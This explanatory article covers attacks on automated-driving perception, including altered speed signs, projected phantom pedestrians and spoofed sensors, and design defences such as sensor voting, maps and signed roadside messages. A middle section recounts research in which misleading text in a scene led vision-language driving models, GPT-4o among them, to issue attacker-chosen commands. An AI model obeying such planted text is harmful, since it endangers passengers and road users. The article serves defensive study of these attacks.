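# Limiting reliance on cameras to reduce attacks on automated driving

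## How driving systems perceive the road, and what reducing opportunity means

Automated driving ranges from cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead to driverless taxis. All of it depends on perception, the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the road, its users and its rules. Cameras do much of this work because they cost little and record colour, shape and print well. Signs, signals and lane markings use these features to convey meaning because road authorities designed them for human eyes.

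That dependence creates a security problem, because a person can change what a camera records without touching the car. Engineers can make the vision software harder to fool, and they can also let fewer safety-critical decisions rest on cameras alone, so that fooling a camera achieves less. Criminologists call the second approach opportunity reduction, which means preventing offences by changing the situation so that they are harder, riskier or less rewarding. The evidence for it comes from ordinary crime such as theft and vandalism, so applying it to a car's sensors takes some care. In particular, accidents and attacks need to be considered separately, because an attacker can look for the weakest sensor. A radar that helps in fog may or may not help against a person who knows the radar is there.

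### From sensor to brake

If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h on a city street, the car will reach them in just under three seconds unless it brakes. A hard stop on a dry road takes about 14 metres, so the system has about 26 metres, or a little under two seconds, to detect the pedestrian and start braking.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", security researchers' term for a survey that organizes a field), divide what a driving system does with sensor data into perception, planning and control. Perception starts with detection. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that engineers fit to example images, lists the objects it detects in each camera frame. Each entry has a box around part of the image, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Tracking software links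 the boxes from frame to frame, so a pedestrian detected in the first, second and fourth frames remains one object with a position and a speed. Prediction extends that track a few seconds ahead. If the pedestrian's predicted path meets the car's, the planner computes a slower speed, and control turns that speed into commands for the brakes.

Each stage uses the previous stage's output without checking it. The brake controller does not recheck the image, so an attacker who adds a false entry to the detector's list may not need to tamper with any later stage. A false-object attack makes the system perceive something that is not there. It typically causes phantom braking, in which an automated system brakes when nothing on the road requires it. An object-hiding attack makes the system miss a real object.

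Errors can also disappear before they affect how the car drives. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, another survey of the same genre, followed sensor errors through the whole chain in 121 papers and stress that fooling one component does not guarantee harm on the road. They grade each error on several scales, including how precisely the attacker controls it, how continuously it lasts and how close to the car it appears. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames gets at most a middling grade for continuity. Tracking can raise that grade, because software that fills gaps in a real pedestrian's track also fills gaps in a false one. Tracking can also filter out an error. In the scene above, at 20 frames a second, the system has nearly 40 frames to work with, and hiding the pedestrian in three of them probably changes nothing.

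One worked example is a vehicle that exists only in false lidar signals. To cause hard braking directly, the false vehicle has to appear very close to the car, but creating one within about five metres is still difficult against modern sensors. An attacker can more easily make a false vehicle appear farther away and move steadily over many frames. The prediction system then forecasts that it will enter the car's path, and the planner brakes in response to that forecast.

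Zhang and colleagues assume this modular chain and leave out systems in which one learned network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Such a system may have no intermediate list of objects to check against another sensor's list.

### What each source of information measures

A sensing modality is a physical way of sensing, such as camera, lidar or radar. A camera measures the brightness and colour of light from each direction, but not distance. The software has to infer distance from the apparent size of familiar objects, the difference between two cameras' views or the way the scene shifts as the car moves. A camera-only system, which views the road through cameras alone, has to infer all distances this way. In the method Khan and colleagues describe, the software extracts features from several cameras' images and projects them onto a flat plan of the ground. Cameras also perform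 poorly in low light.

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. A pulse that returns after 267 billionths of a second has travelled 80 metres, so the surface that reflected it is 40 metres away. Many thousands of these measurements make up a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. In the street scene, the cloud would roughly show the height and width of a person 40 metres ahead. It would not show whether the traffic light behind that person was red, and it would capture little of a sign's content. Because lidar relies on receiving its own light back, it is vulnerable to spoofing, in which an attacker sends a sensor false signals that it accepts as real.

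Radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves. Automotive radar usually transmits a signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing signal has reached a higher frequency, and the difference between the two gives the distance. An object's motion also shifts the echo's frequency, so radar can measure relative speed directly, while a camera system has to work it out from successive frames. Radar keeps working in fog and rain, but its angular resolution is coarse, and it can be hard to distinguish the echo of a stopped car from that of a bridge above it.

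Maps and satellite positioning do not detect moving objects around the car, such as pedestrians. A detailed map stores lanes, speed limits and the locations of traffic signals as of the last survey, so it can miss recent roadworks. A positioning receiver computes the car's location from satellite signals, and motion sensors keep the estimate updated when those signals fail, as in a tunnel. Maps and positioning also depend on each other, since a stored speed limit is useful only if the system has placed the car on the right road. An attacker who falsifies the position can make the system use the wrong entry from an accurate map.

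Most developers of driverless cars use sensor fusion, combining data from several sensors into one description of the scene. The consequences of an error in that description depend partly on whether a person or the system is driving. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* summarises the industry's six-level scale. At levels 0 to 2 the driver remains in charge, even where a level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates. At level 3 the system drives but can call on a human to take over, level 4 is driverless under limited conditions, and level 5 is driverless without those limits. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) treats crash avoidance at levels 3 to 5 as part of the automated system's job. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, an attentive level 2 driver may notice, but in a car with nobody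 at the wheel only another part of the system can correct the error.

### Why a vision model errs where a person would not

Engineers train a network to recognise stop signs by giving it many labelled images and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, rather than by writing rules for what a sign looks like. The network can learn any pattern that predicts the labels in those images, including patterns a person would not use or even notice. This difference from human perception seldom shows on ordinary roads, but it does when someone constructs an adversarial input, which is designed so that the model's patterns lead to a wrong answer while a person still reads the input correctly.

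In a simplified model, the software scores an image by multiplying each pixel's value, between 0 and 1, by a weight and adding up the results. It reports a pedestrian when the score passes a threshold. If every pixel changes by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, each change raises the score. The total increase is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With a million pixels, weights of size 0.001 and an ε of 0.01, the score rises by 10. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the score by about 0.01. A person would hardly notice either change. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many behave enough like one over small changes for the same effect to occur.

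On a road, an attacker cannot control individual pixels in the camera's image. They have to change an object or the light falling on it, and the change has to keep working as the car approaches and the angle and daylight vary. Physical attacks therefore tend to be visible, though a passer-by who sees marks on a sign still reads it as usual.

Some deceptions need no flaw of this kind. A flat picture of a pedestrian does look like a pedestrian, so a detector that has learned to label appearances is, in a sense, right to label it as one. People recognise it as a picture because it has no depth, never moves a limb and stands in an odd place. Lidar could help by measuring that the surface is flat. It could do very little about an altered sign, which still has the correct shape and position.

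### Situational crime prevention

The criminology also separates the person from the setting. In the 1960s and 1970s, British Home Office researchers studying the treatment of young offenders noticed that a boy's chances of absconding or reoffending while he lived in an institution seemed to depend more on its regime than on his personality or background. Ronald Clarke, who worked there, later developed an approach that changes the offender's circumstances rather than his character. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, defines it by three features. The measures target highly specific forms of crime. They manage, design or manipulate the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible. They also make the crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable in the judgment of a wide range of offenders.

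Clarke applies the first feature strictly. In one British city, burglars who wanted cash or jewellery went on foot to older houses near the centre, while those who wanted televisions drove to newer suburbs, and the two problems needed different remedies. By the same reasoning, false-object attacks and object-hiding attacks are separate problems, even when the same person commits both with the same materials.

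The classification of techniques has grown over time, from 12 to 16 and then to 25. UNODC's *25 Opportunity reducing techniques*, a teaching table from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, arranges them in five groups of five:

- increase the effort, for example with steering column locks;
- increase the risks, with better street lighting or security guards;
- reduce the rewards, with ink tags that spoil stolen clothes;
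- reduce provocations, with separate enclosures for rival football fans;
- remove excuses, with roadside boards that display a driver's speed.

The provocations group came out of a dispute with the psychologist Richard Wortley, who had argued that situations can create the inclination to offend, through prompts, social pressure and frustration, as well as offer openings to people who already have it. He also warned that conspicuous barriers may provoke a committed offender into trying harder. In *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, Cornish and Clarke (2003) added many of his techniques to their table but kept the motivated offender as the default assumption. They reasoned that a ready offender needs only one opening, whereas most provocations have to accumulate over a long time before they make anybody ready. Security engineers similarly take an attacker as given and ask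 what he could achieve.

A companion theory, the routine activity approach of Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson, explains where opportunities come from. A predatory crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. The guardian is usually someone such as a neighbour or co-worker whose presence discourages the crime, and seldom a police officer. Felson and Clarke (1998) conclude in *Opportunity Makes the Thief* that crime can rise without an increase in offenders. Their best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale. They describe a target's risk by its value to the offender, its inertia (how heavy it is to move), its visibility and the access to it. Visibility and access have counterparts in an attack on perception, because a car's cameras face a public road and anyone can stand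 beside that road. Inertia has no obvious counterpart. The driver of a level 2 car is also a guardian of a sort, which a driverless taxi lacks.

The standard objection to reducing opportunity is displacement, which means that offenders move to another target, method, place or time. Felson and Clarke add a fifth form, a switch to a different kind of crime. In their clearest example, thieves increasingly took older cars without steering locks after Britain introduced the locks on all new cars from 1971. Evaluations usually find that displacement is partial, which Felson and Clarke explain by saying that offenders move on only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. With automated cars, attackers could shift to models that still rely on cameras alone, or switch from deceiving cameras to spoofing lidar or satellite positioning.

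The benefits of a security measure can also spread beyond the places it covers. When the University of Surrey put up a camera to watch its car parks, thefts and vandalism there fell from 138 in the year before to 65 in the year after, and they fell just as much in the one car park that buildings hid from the camera. Felson and Clarke call this diffusion of benefits and suggest that offenders are unsure how far a new measure reaches and overestimate it. The effect tends to fade as they find out. A would-be attacker who cannot tell which cars carry a second sensor might leave all of them alone, though a model's sensors are often public knowledge. Nobody has a comparable count of real attacks on perception, and the 48 works that Khan and colleagues survey are research studies.

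### Car security at Michigan State

MSUToday's *How vulnerable is your car to cyberattacks?* (2019) presents work by Michigan State University criminologist Thomas Holt as the first use of criminal justice theory on smart vehicles. Holt easily identified offenders and targets, but he found a gap in guardianship because nobody was technically responsible for the cars' central computer systems. He concluded that vehicle and equipment manufacturers are the guardians whether or not they accept the role. He also concluded that the role is ongoing, because software needs repeated updates, whereas a recall fixes a faulty part once. This advice is harder to apply to sensors, because a manufacturer can send out better vision software but cannot add a missing radar through an update.

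Polanco and Cheng (2022) presented the approach at a software engineering conference in *Situational crime prevention for automotive cybersecurity*. Polanco (2025) sets it out at length in a doctoral dissertation that drew on input from Ford, *Enabling a Multi-Pronged Socio-Technical Approach to Address Automotive Cybersecurity*. The framework keeps four of the five groups of techniques and drops the one on provocations, which leaves the 16 techniques of Clarke's 1997 classification. Each entry under a technique records a countermeasure, the part of the vehicle's environment where it applies, the person it concerns and the attack it prevents. For example, one entry under target hardening lists an on-board firewall, for the customer, against attacks that flood a system with traffic. A searchable database holds the entries and material from online forums where car enthusiasts discuss weaknesses.

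Polanco also rates attacks by the knowledge, vehicle access and time they require, and by the danger they pose. Copying a key fob's signal, for instance, takes less expertise than breaking into the unit that connects a car to the mobile network, but it is less dangerous because it works on a parked car.

The Michigan State dissertation describes eleven ways into a vehicle, including the diagnostic port, Bluetooth, the radio and wireless updates, but not cameras, lidar or radar. The closest entry is the tyre-pressure sensor, whose wireless messages an attacker can fake. Cameras, lidar and radar are missing because the dissertation is about intrusion into a car's computers and communications, and someone who alters a road sign doesn't enter any system. The framework's categories fit such an attacker well enough, but the dissertation doesn't test them on this kind of attack. It offers a way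 to sort countermeasures more than evidence that they reduce crime.

### Five ways of relying less on cameras

Applied to perception, opportunity reduction can take five forms, and designers can combine them.

1. Add another modality. Lidar or radar can contradict a camera, so the attacker needs a second trick or one trick that works on both. In Clarke's terms this increases the effort.
2. Take the information from a non-visual source. If the speed limit comes from a map, altering the sign gains nothing, which reduces the reward. The map and the positioning system become targets in their turn.
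3. Require agreement before acting. The system brakes, or accepts a new speed limit, only when enough of its sources support the decision.
4. Restrict operating conditions. The operator keeps the vehicle to certain roads, speeds or weather, and so away from the places where a deceived camera would do most damage. Inside those limits the attack works as well as it did before.
5. Keep an independent fallback. A separate system with its own sensors and computing can stop the car when the main system fails, provided that the attack has not reached it as well.

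An extra sensor does little by itself if the software can override its readings. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker's error gets through sensor fusion only if it dominates the combined result. A camera error may do so easily in a design that gives the camera more weight than the lidar. The rule for combining sensor data therefore deserves as much attention as the number of sensors.

### What agreement rules do to an attacker

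Here, a channel means a sensor together with the software that decides from its data whether there is an obstacle ahead. Suppose a car has two channels, say camera and lidar, and brakes when either reports an obstacle. An attacker can then stop the car by fooling only the camera into reporting a pedestrian who isn't there. Hiding a real pedestrian is harder, because the attacker has to fool both channels. If the car instead brakes only when both channels report an obstacle, the attacker has to fool both to make it brake for a false pedestrian, but can keep it from braking for a real one by fooling either.

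| The car brakes when | Channels to fool to create a false object | Channels to fool to hide a real object |
|---|---|---|
| its only channel reports an obstacle | 1 | 1 |
| either of two channels reports one | 1 | 2 |
| both of two channels report one | 2 | 1 |
| at least two of three channels report one | 2 | 2 |

In general, if the car brakes when at least *k* of *n* channels report an obstacle, an attacker has to fool *k* channels to create a false object. To hide a real one, he has to fool *n* − *k* + 1, so that at most *k* − 1 still report it. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1. With two channels the total is three, so one of the attacks requires fooling only one channel, and the designer can only choose which attack that is. With three channels the total is four, and setting *k* to 2 forces the attacker to fool two channels for either attack.

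With two channels, whether the car should brake on one report or wait for both depends on which error is worse. Missing a pedestrian is usually worse than stopping needlessly, which favours braking on either report. But the car then brakes for every false alarm from either channel, and a needless stop is also dangerous on a fast road with traffic close behind.

Real systems seldom use such simple votes. Khan and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which merges raw or lightly processed data before the software looks for objects, from late fusion, which compares the finished results of separate channels. In late fusion, the software may project a lidar box into the camera image and count the two detections as one object if the boxes overlap by more than a set amount. Software that keeps a box with no match follows the "either" rule in the table, while software that discards it follows the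 "both" rule. Early fusion has no separate votes, and the balance between the sensors lies somewhere in the network's learned parameters.

The table also assumes that an attacker must deceive each channel separately. This assumption fails when there is a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw makes several supposedly independent channels fail together. For example, two cameras running the same software offer little more protection than one against an input designed to fool that software.

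A channel can also fail without an attack. At night, for example, a camera may miss a pedestrian, and under a two-of-three rule an attacker then has to fool only one of the other two channels to hide that person. When a channel stops working completely, the designer has to decide what rule applies to the remaining two. If either one can report an object on its own, a single deception is again enough to create a false object, and if both must agree, a single deception is enough to hide a real one. Blinding a sensor generally takes less skill than deceiving it, so an attacker may prefer to disable one channel and then deceive another under the weaker rule.

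## Road signs: reading them by camera or taking the rule from a map

Voting between channels works only if more than one of them can observe the fact in question. Lidar and radar can both detect a solid object in the road, but usually only the camera can detect that the speed limit has dropped from 55 mph to 35. An attacker who changes a sign therefore has to fool only one sensor, even on a car with several kinds. A useful check has to come from a source that doesn't observe the sign, such as a stored map or a digital message from the road authority. How much a car should rely on such a source over its camera depends partly on how well sign attacks work against real cars, and the evidence on that has shifted more than once since 2017.

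### From laboratory classifiers to a production car

In the best-known experiment, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered a stop sign so that software classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They searched for a single alteration that would work on average over many photographs of the sign, taken from different distances and angles. They designed it to look like graffiti, which drivers see often and ignore.

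The attack made the software give the intended wrong answer in 100 per cent of still images and in 84.8 per cent of frames sampled from video, which was shot with a phone on a car approaching at up to 20 mph. The software read the unaltered sign correctly every time. The attack also worked against a second program in 80 per cent of still images and 87.5 per cent of video frames.

Both programs were classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, and they had full access to the internals. A classifier only identifies the sign in a picture that already shows little else, whereas a detector must first find the sign in the whole scene. The researchers cropped the classifiers' pictures by hand. With looser, partly random cropping, one program gave the intended wrong answer 70 per cent of the time and a wrong answer of any kind 90 per cent of the time. For the other, the figures were 60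 and 100 per cent. Another group replied within months with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues then reported that an improved version of their attack did fool detectors.

None of this involved a car's own software. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial sign-recognition system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the system in real driving, although the researchers had no access to the system's internals.

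In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported that an altered speed limit sign could make a car accelerate. Its researchers first developed alterations that fooled their own classifier, then tried them on two 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye camera system. The cars read a 35 mph sign as 85. The researchers then simplified the alteration and found that one small change to a single digit was enough. When the driver engaged the adaptive cruise control in a particular way, the cruise control adopted the limit the camera had read, and the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The tester braked well before the car reached that speed.

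A change like that hardly needs the theory of adversarial inputs to explain it, since a person glancing at the sign might misread the digit too. It fooled an older camera, but not a 2020 car with Mobileye's newer version, in what McAfee called very limited testing. McAfee described the work as "highly academic at this time". Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) quotes Mobileye as saying that autonomous vehicles will not rely on sensing alone and will also use other data, such as crowd-sourced maps.

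Attacks have since become harder for a bystander to notice. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys several, including one that made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 by changing only the light on it, and others that are invisible to people or take effect only at night. Someone who notices a defaced stop sign may report it, but these attacks are much less likely to be reported because they are hard to see.

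### What carried over to cars on sale

Researchers had mostly tested sign attacks on academic models, so it was unclear how many would work on production cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, tested published attacks on four such cars. Of 30 combinations of attack and car function, 28 failed. Both successes were against the same car's recognition of stop signs. An attacker who tries a published method on a random car will therefore probably fail, but one who has tested attacks on a particular car model in advance may succeed.

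One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in force for some distance, even if later frames don't show it. Academic tests usually count the share of frames in which an attack works, but that share doesn't reliably predict what a car does when its software retains signs this way.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the camera takes 20 usable frames of a stop sign and an alteration has an independent 85 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each one. If the car follows the majority of frames, as Eykholt and colleagues assumed a vehicle would, the attack almost always succeeds. If the car remembers any single detection, the attack must hide the sign in all 20 frames, and the chance of that is 0.85 to the power of 20, or about 4 per cent.

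Memory helps an attacker who wants to create a false sign. Suppose the software mistakes a roadside pattern for a speed-limit sign in 10 per cent of frames. A majority vote would ignore it. With memory, one detection is enough, and the chance of at least one in 20 frames is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Real frames are not independent, because an alteration that works at one distance tends to work at the next, so hiding a sign is easier than 4 per cent suggests and creating a false one is harder than 88 per cent suggests. Hiding a sign is still harder than creating one, and *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* found the same asymmetry. A designer can make false signs harder to create by requiring several detections in a row before the software stores a sign, but the software will then miss more real ones.

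An attacker who changes a speed limit sign from 35 to 85 causes both problems, hiding the real limit and creating a false one. Memory probably makes the misreading worse, since the car keeps applying a speed limit until another sign or rule replaces it. Newer work is moving toward false signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) study patterns that recognition software accepts as legitimate signs but people don't see as signs.

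### Misleading text and models that drive

A conventional sign recogniser chooses from a fixed list of signs, so an attacker can at most make it report the wrong one. Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. In DriveLM, a research system of this type, the model answers a series of questions about what is ahead and what the car should do. Any readable words in view can influence its answers, even if they are not on a road sign.

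Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this by adding misleading text to the scenes that such models receive. On scenes they had not used to develop the attack, DriveLM running on OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the driving command the attacker wanted 82 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent without the text. With the open model InternVL, the rate was 51 per cent with the text and 33 per cent without it, so the text accounts for much less of the failure.

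They also drove a small robot vehicle towards a second one that blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4 per cent of trials without misleading text in view, and in 88 or 93 per cent with it, depending on the arrangement. In one case the model's written explanation included a possible collision but then used the text as evidence that moving forward was safe. UC Santa Cruz (2026), where much of the team works, describes this as the first academic study of such attacks on AI systems that control physical machines. The weakness extends well beyond driving. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading printed text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 per cent on average. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

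Training a model to ignore words in the scene would stop these attacks, but it would also make the model useless on a road. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty "trust boundary confusion" in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* In their example, the instruction "turn right" could direct a car around a roadblock, belong to a car park the driver has no interest in, or come from someone luring the car off a cliff, and the pixels don't show who put the words there.

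The tests covered seven models, mainly on image editing and household tasks rather than driving. Most of the models read the text well but made little use of it. GPT-5, for example, acted on under 4 per cent of the helpful notices. A defence that uses separate agents to extract the text, decide whether to follow it and plan raised GPT-5's figure to 97 per cent. With this defence, misleading text succeeded in at most about 3 per cent of cases for any model, but one of the smaller models still followed only 38 per cent of helpful notices.

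A judging agent of this kind probably works best when the false text is absurd in its setting, such as an instruction to drive off a cliff. A speed limit of 50 where the real one is 30 gives the agent much less evidence that the text is false.

### What lidar and radar can and cannot add

A lidar that measures every tenth of a degree places its points about 7 centimetres apart at 40 metres. The digits on an ordinary US speed-limit sign are about 25 centimetres high, so three or four rows of points fall on each digit. That is too few to tell a 3 from an 8, even though lidar also records how strongly each point reflects. Radar detects at most the metal plate. For the 2016 Teslas, a lidar or radar reading could have confirmed that a sign was there, but not which number was on it.

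Stop signs are a partial exception. In the United States the octagon is reserved for them, so a lidar close enough to resolve the outline could help detect when a camera has misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign. This check would not help if an attacker put up a fake octagonal stop sign.

These sensors are more useful against the consequences of a misread sign. In the robot experiment by Burbano and colleagues, the text was false but a real vehicle blocked the path, and a braking channel with its own lidar or radar could have stopped the robot regardless of the language model's output. Radar also measures the speed of surrounding traffic. If a dozen cars are driving at 35 mph, a new limit of 85 is suspicious. Neither check works on an empty road, where a car that accepts the false limit will speed up. At 85 mph it has nearly six times the kinetic energy it has at 35, and needs nearly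 six times the distance to brake.

### Taking the limit from a map

To look up a speed limit, the car estimates its position, matches that position to a stretch of road in the map, and reads the limit stored for that stretch and direction. An altered sign does not affect any of these steps.

Even without an attack, a car often matches its position to the wrong road on the map. A motorway and the service road beside it may be only 20 metres apart and have limits that differ by 30 mph, so a small position error can give the car the wrong limit. An attacker could cause the same mistake by faking the satellite signal. A council can also change a limit in an afternoon, and the map will be wrong until someone resurveys the road and the car downloads the update.

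Crowd-sourced maps, the sort Mobileye had in mind, shorten that delay by collecting what passing cars observe. But this makes the map less independent, because the stored limit comes from the same kind of camera that the map is supposed to check. If every passing car reads a defaced 35 as 85 for a month, the error could enter the map. The operator can guard against this by checking large changes against the road authority's records before adding them to the map. An attacker would also need an alteration that works on many cars and stays up unnoticed, which is much harder than fooling one car once.

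### The European rules

Since July 2024, the European Union has required every new car to have intelligent speed assistance, which determines the current speed limit and alerts a driver who exceeds it. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 allows the system to take the limit from road signs, infrastructure signals, electronic maps or a combination of these. The manufacturer also chooses whether the system responds with a sound, a vibration, resistance in the accelerator pedal or an automatic reduction in speed. The driver can override the system at any time and can switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

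To be approved under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958, the system has to show the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance on a test drive over several types of public road. The 90 per cent threshold is a pass mark for ordinary driving and does not measure how accurate the system is once owners are using it, or how well it withstands tampering.

The delegated regulation also gives explicit numerical signs at the roadside priority over any other information in the car. That makes legal sense, because the driver has to obey the sign and not the map. But if someone alters the number on a sign and the camera accepts it, the car uses the altered number even where the map has the correct one.

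This does little harm in a warning system. If the camera reads 130 km/h where the limit is 50, the car fails to warn a speeding driver, who is no worse off than in a car without the system. If it reads 30 on a motorway, the car sounds a warning or pushes back on the pedal, and the driver can override it. The same priority rule is much riskier when the number also sets the speed of a cruise control or a driverless taxi, because reading too high a limit then makes the car accelerate.

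### When the camera reads 85 and the map says 35

Suppose a car is travelling at 35 mph on a road with a 35 mph limit when it passes a repeater sign that somebody has altered. The camera reads the limit as 85, but the map lists it as 35. Under a camera-first rule, the car accelerates. Any of three other rules would keep it at 35 here: putting the map first, taking the lower limit, or keeping the old limit until both sources agree on a new one.

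Now suppose a road crew has put up a genuine 35 mph sign that morning on a 55 mph road. The camera reads it correctly, but the map still lists 55. A map-first car drives past the workers 20 mph too fast, and so does a car that waits for the camera and map to agree before changing speed. A car that takes the lower of the two limits slows to 35, and so does a camera-first car, although the camera-first rule failed in the first case.

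The table adds three cases: an attacker alters the roadworks sign, someone puts up a fake sign with a low limit, and the authority has recently raised the limit. Speeds are in miles per hour.

| Situation | True limit | Camera | Map | Camera first | Map first | Lower of the two | Old limit until both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered permanent sign | 35 | 85 | 35 | 85 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
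| Roadworks missing from the map | 35 | 35 | 55 | 35 | 55 | 35 | 55 |
| Altered roadworks sign | 35 | 85 | 55 | 85 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| False low limit | 55 | 15 | 55 | 15 | 55 | 15 | 55 |
| Limit recently raised | 55 | 55 | 35 | 55 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

No rule gets every row right. Taking the lower number is the best choice if speeding is the main worry, because an attacker must corrupt both sources to make the car exceed the limit on a road that the map describes correctly. But a single false sign can still slow the car to 15 mph in fast traffic. This is the same trade-off as with the two channels in the previous section, since requiring both sources for an increase lets either one alone cause a decrease.

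The second and fourth rows show a limit of any such rule. In both, the camera reads a number well below the map's. One sign comes from a road crew and the other from a prankster, but the software can't tell them apart from the two numbers alone. It could also look for cones, barriers and workers, but that evidence would come from the camera too, and a false sign can stand beside real cones.

### Capping what one sign can do

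Designers can also limit the damage when a car accepts a false sign. The simplest check is whether the speed limit it reads is plausible for the road. Only one road in the United States, a toll road in Texas, has a limit of 85 mph, so software with the car's approximate location could have rejected McAfee's 85 without having the true limit.

False but plausible speed limits need a different kind of cap. The car might accept any reduction at once but raise its speed by no more than 10 mph in response to one sign. The 35 mph sign altered to read 85 would then take the car only to 45 mph, with about 1.7 times its original kinetic energy rather than nearly six times. Limiting acceleration also helps. At one metre per second squared, a car needs about 22 seconds and 600 metres to go from 35 to 85 mph, which gives a driver time to notice the error and may bring another sign into view. A driverless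 taxi has no driver to notice, so it would depend on another sign.

The cap also blocks legitimate increases. A car that leaves a 35 mph street for a 65 mph motorway has to gain 30 mph on the slip road, and if it stops accelerating at 45 mph, it is a hazard to the traffic behind it. The cap therefore needs an exception where the map confirms the higher limit, which again depends on the car knowing its position accurately. Capping reductions is harder to justify, because a sharp drop in the limit is often real and urgent.

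### Messages that prove who sent them

A digital signature can distinguish a road crew's sign from a prankster's by establishing who issued it. The road authority's transmitter holds a secret key. For each message, such as "35 mph between these two points until 18:00 on Friday", it uses the key to compute a long number that depends on every character of the message. The car checks that number with a matching public key, and a certificate from an organisation the manufacturer trusts confirms that the public key belongs to the authority. If someone changes 35 to 85, the check fails, and nobody can compute a number that would pass without the secret key. Because the message includes the place and time, the car can reject a recording replayed on another road or the following week.

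With such a message, the car can slow for the real roadworks in the table even though the map doesn't show them. The false 15 is harder to deal with because it arrives without a message, as nearly every genuine sign does today. The car therefore can't treat a missing message as proof of tampering unless the road authority has committed to sending one for every temporary limit. Motorway operators in Germany and Austria have begun to equip roadworks trailers with transmitters for signed warnings. This is a start on the roads where speeds are highest, but small contractors working on village streets will probably be among the last to have transmitters.

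Signatures don't prevent every attack or mistake. An attacker can jam the radio signal, which leaves the car to rely on its camera and map. An attacker can also steal a trailer with its key inside, and then the authority has to revoke the certificate and the cars have to receive notice of the revocation. If a worker types the wrong limit, the message will still carry a valid signature.

### Limits that change with the clock

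School zones pose several of these difficulties even without an attacker. The lower limit may apply only at certain hours on school days, or only while a beacon flashes. A map can store the hours, but it also needs the school calendar, which won't include unplanned closures such as snow days. A camera has to read a small plate of text or detect the flashing beacon. If the beacon had a transmitter, it could send a signed message giving the current limit.

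NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, received a petition on 23 September 2026 alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones with the automated system engaged (*ODI Resume*, 2026). On 9 October it opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition. The review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists four reported incidents, three of them from social media, with no crashes or injuries. The petition does not concern an attack, and its claims remain allegations. Even if the cars did speed past schools, the cause could be a sign that the cameras missed, a stored limit without its hours, or a planner that had the correct limit but kept pace with the traffic. A better source for the limit would help with the first two causes but not the third.

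## Projected and painted images that a second sensor could expose

Lidar and radar can both detect a person standing in the road, though neither can read a speed limit. If an attacker shows a camera a picture of a pedestrian, a car with either sensor can check whether someone is there. In 2020, researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel reported that a car with radar still braked for such a picture in their tests.

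### A flat pedestrian and a car with radar

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). The Mobileye 630 PRO is a camera-based device that warns the driver but does not steer or brake. Autopilot, which they tested in a Tesla Model X, steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. Tesla's press kit, quoted by Ars Technica in *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, listed eight external cameras, a radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors. Ultrasonic sensors time echoes of sound and reach only a few metres, so beyond that range the radar was the only check on the cameras.

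The team projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road while the Tesla approached at 18 mph. The car showed a pedestrian on its dashboard display and braked to 14 mph. In another test, projected lane lines made the Tesla steer towards the oncoming lane, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images*. A projected road sign made the Mobileye device show its driver the wrong speed limit.

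Later in 2020 the team repeated the attack on a Tesla with the newer Hardware 3 computer, using a digital screen instead of a projector. A stop sign that appeared in an advertisement for about half a second made the car stop in the middle of a campus road. Light leaves no physical evidence, so this attack is less risky for the attacker than defacing a sign. Threatpost reported early in 2020 that the researchers knew of no such attack outside their own tests.

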